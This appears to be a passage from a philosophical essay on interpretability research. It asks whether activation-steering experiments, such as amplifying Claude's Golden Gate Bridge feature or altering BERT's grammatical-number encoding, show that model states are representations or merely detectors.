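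The best-known example dates from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a network that redescribes a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to photographs of it, so it had a good deal of constancy. But the mentions and photographs were all part of the current input, so responding to them doesn't show that the feature can work when the input has nothing to do with the bridge.

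To steer the model, the researchers held the feature at a strength of their choice. In symbols,

h′ = h + (c − a)d

where h is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction, a is its present strength and c is the chosen strength. In a conversation about cooking, a would be about 0, so setting c to 10 adds 10d to the activations. As Yetman describes, when the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal level, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even described itself as the bridge. They did something similar with a feature for brain science. The model normally gave "physics" as the most interesting science, but with this feature turned up it answered "neuroscience".

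A model doesn't act quite this way when the target is present. Claude doesn't start describing itself as a bridge when you show it a photograph of the bridge. At such high strengths, the feature seems to work more like an instruction about what to discuss. Grammatical number is a clearer case. When Hao changed how BERT encodes number, its verbs changed as they would for a subject of the other number.

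Even then, the experiment tests only half of what decoupling requires. For a state that depends only on the current input, we can write

r = f(x)

b = g(r, x)

where x is the input, r is the state and b is the behaviour. Steering replaces r with a value that the experimenter chooses and leaves g as it was. If b then suits a plural subject, we learn that the later parts of the model rely on r and don't simply go back to the noun. We learn nothing about f, which determines whether the model could ever produce that value by itself.

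If steering were enough to show decoupling, a gun would qualify, because tapping its firing pin makes it fire as if someone had pulled the trigger. The retina would qualify too. In an example from Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, pressing on a closed eye makes you see spots of light, because retinal cells respond to pressure as well as to light. But steering the retina this way doesn't show that it can represent light that isn't there.

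Steering gives good evidence about a state's content. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but not because of what any of its states are about. Stimulating the right neurons, however, might make the frog snap at a worm that isn't there. If shifting a network's activations along the plural direction produces plural verbs, and shifting them along random directions does not, the effect is more like stimulating those neurons than like the stroke.

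Baker and colleagues also discuss outsiders who exploit a system's states. Some birds, for example, pretend to be injured to lure a predator away from their young. The trick works only because the predator already uses its state for injured prey when it hunts. An engineer who turns up the bridge feature is in much the same position, and the engineer's success shows only that the model uses the feature.

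For grammatical number, researchers could test whether the plural state can occur without a plural subject by asking a model which verb "The man in the park" would take if its subject were plural. This prompt contains no plural subject, but it does contain the word "plural", so they would also need a control prompt that mentions the word without making the request. If the usual plural state appeared, and suppressing it changed the answer from "are" to "is", then the state would be decouplable, and the assumption that only a plural subject can activate it would be false.

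The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku already have evidence of both kinds, from the prompt about Dallas and from the swap with California.

### What "detector" would leave out

Researchers would lose less than one might expect by calling the number state a detector until somebody runs that experiment. The label would not change any prediction about what happens when they remove the state, which is Krakauer and Ramsey's point about causal mediators. A detector can also be wrong, as when a smoke detector gives a false alarm. And one detector explains why the network produces "are" after thousands of different sentences as economically as one representation does.

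Calling a state a "detector" describes only what switches it on. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa quote Rosa Cao, who wants representations to connect facts about wiring with the abilities that scientists set out to explain. "The model wrote 'are' because it represented the subject as plural" makes that connection, because it shows why a plural verb suited the state. "The model wrote 'are' because its plural detector was on" makes it only if we add that this detector makes plural verbs more likely.

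If a state that detects plural subjects only affects the verb, we can call it a detector and add that one effect to the description. But if it also led the model to write "they" and "themselves" later in the text, and to answer "more than one" when asked how many people were in the park, the list of effects would keep growing. "Represents the subject as plural" would cover them all and predict others. Researchers can tell which kind of state they have by changing it and checking pronouns and answers as well as verbs. If only the verb changes, calling the state a detector leaves out almost nothing.

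Calling the Texas features "detectors" would be much more misleading. Someone who heard that Claude had a Texas detector would expect it to stay off until the text mentioned Texas, but the features became active on the prompt about Dallas without any mention of Texas.
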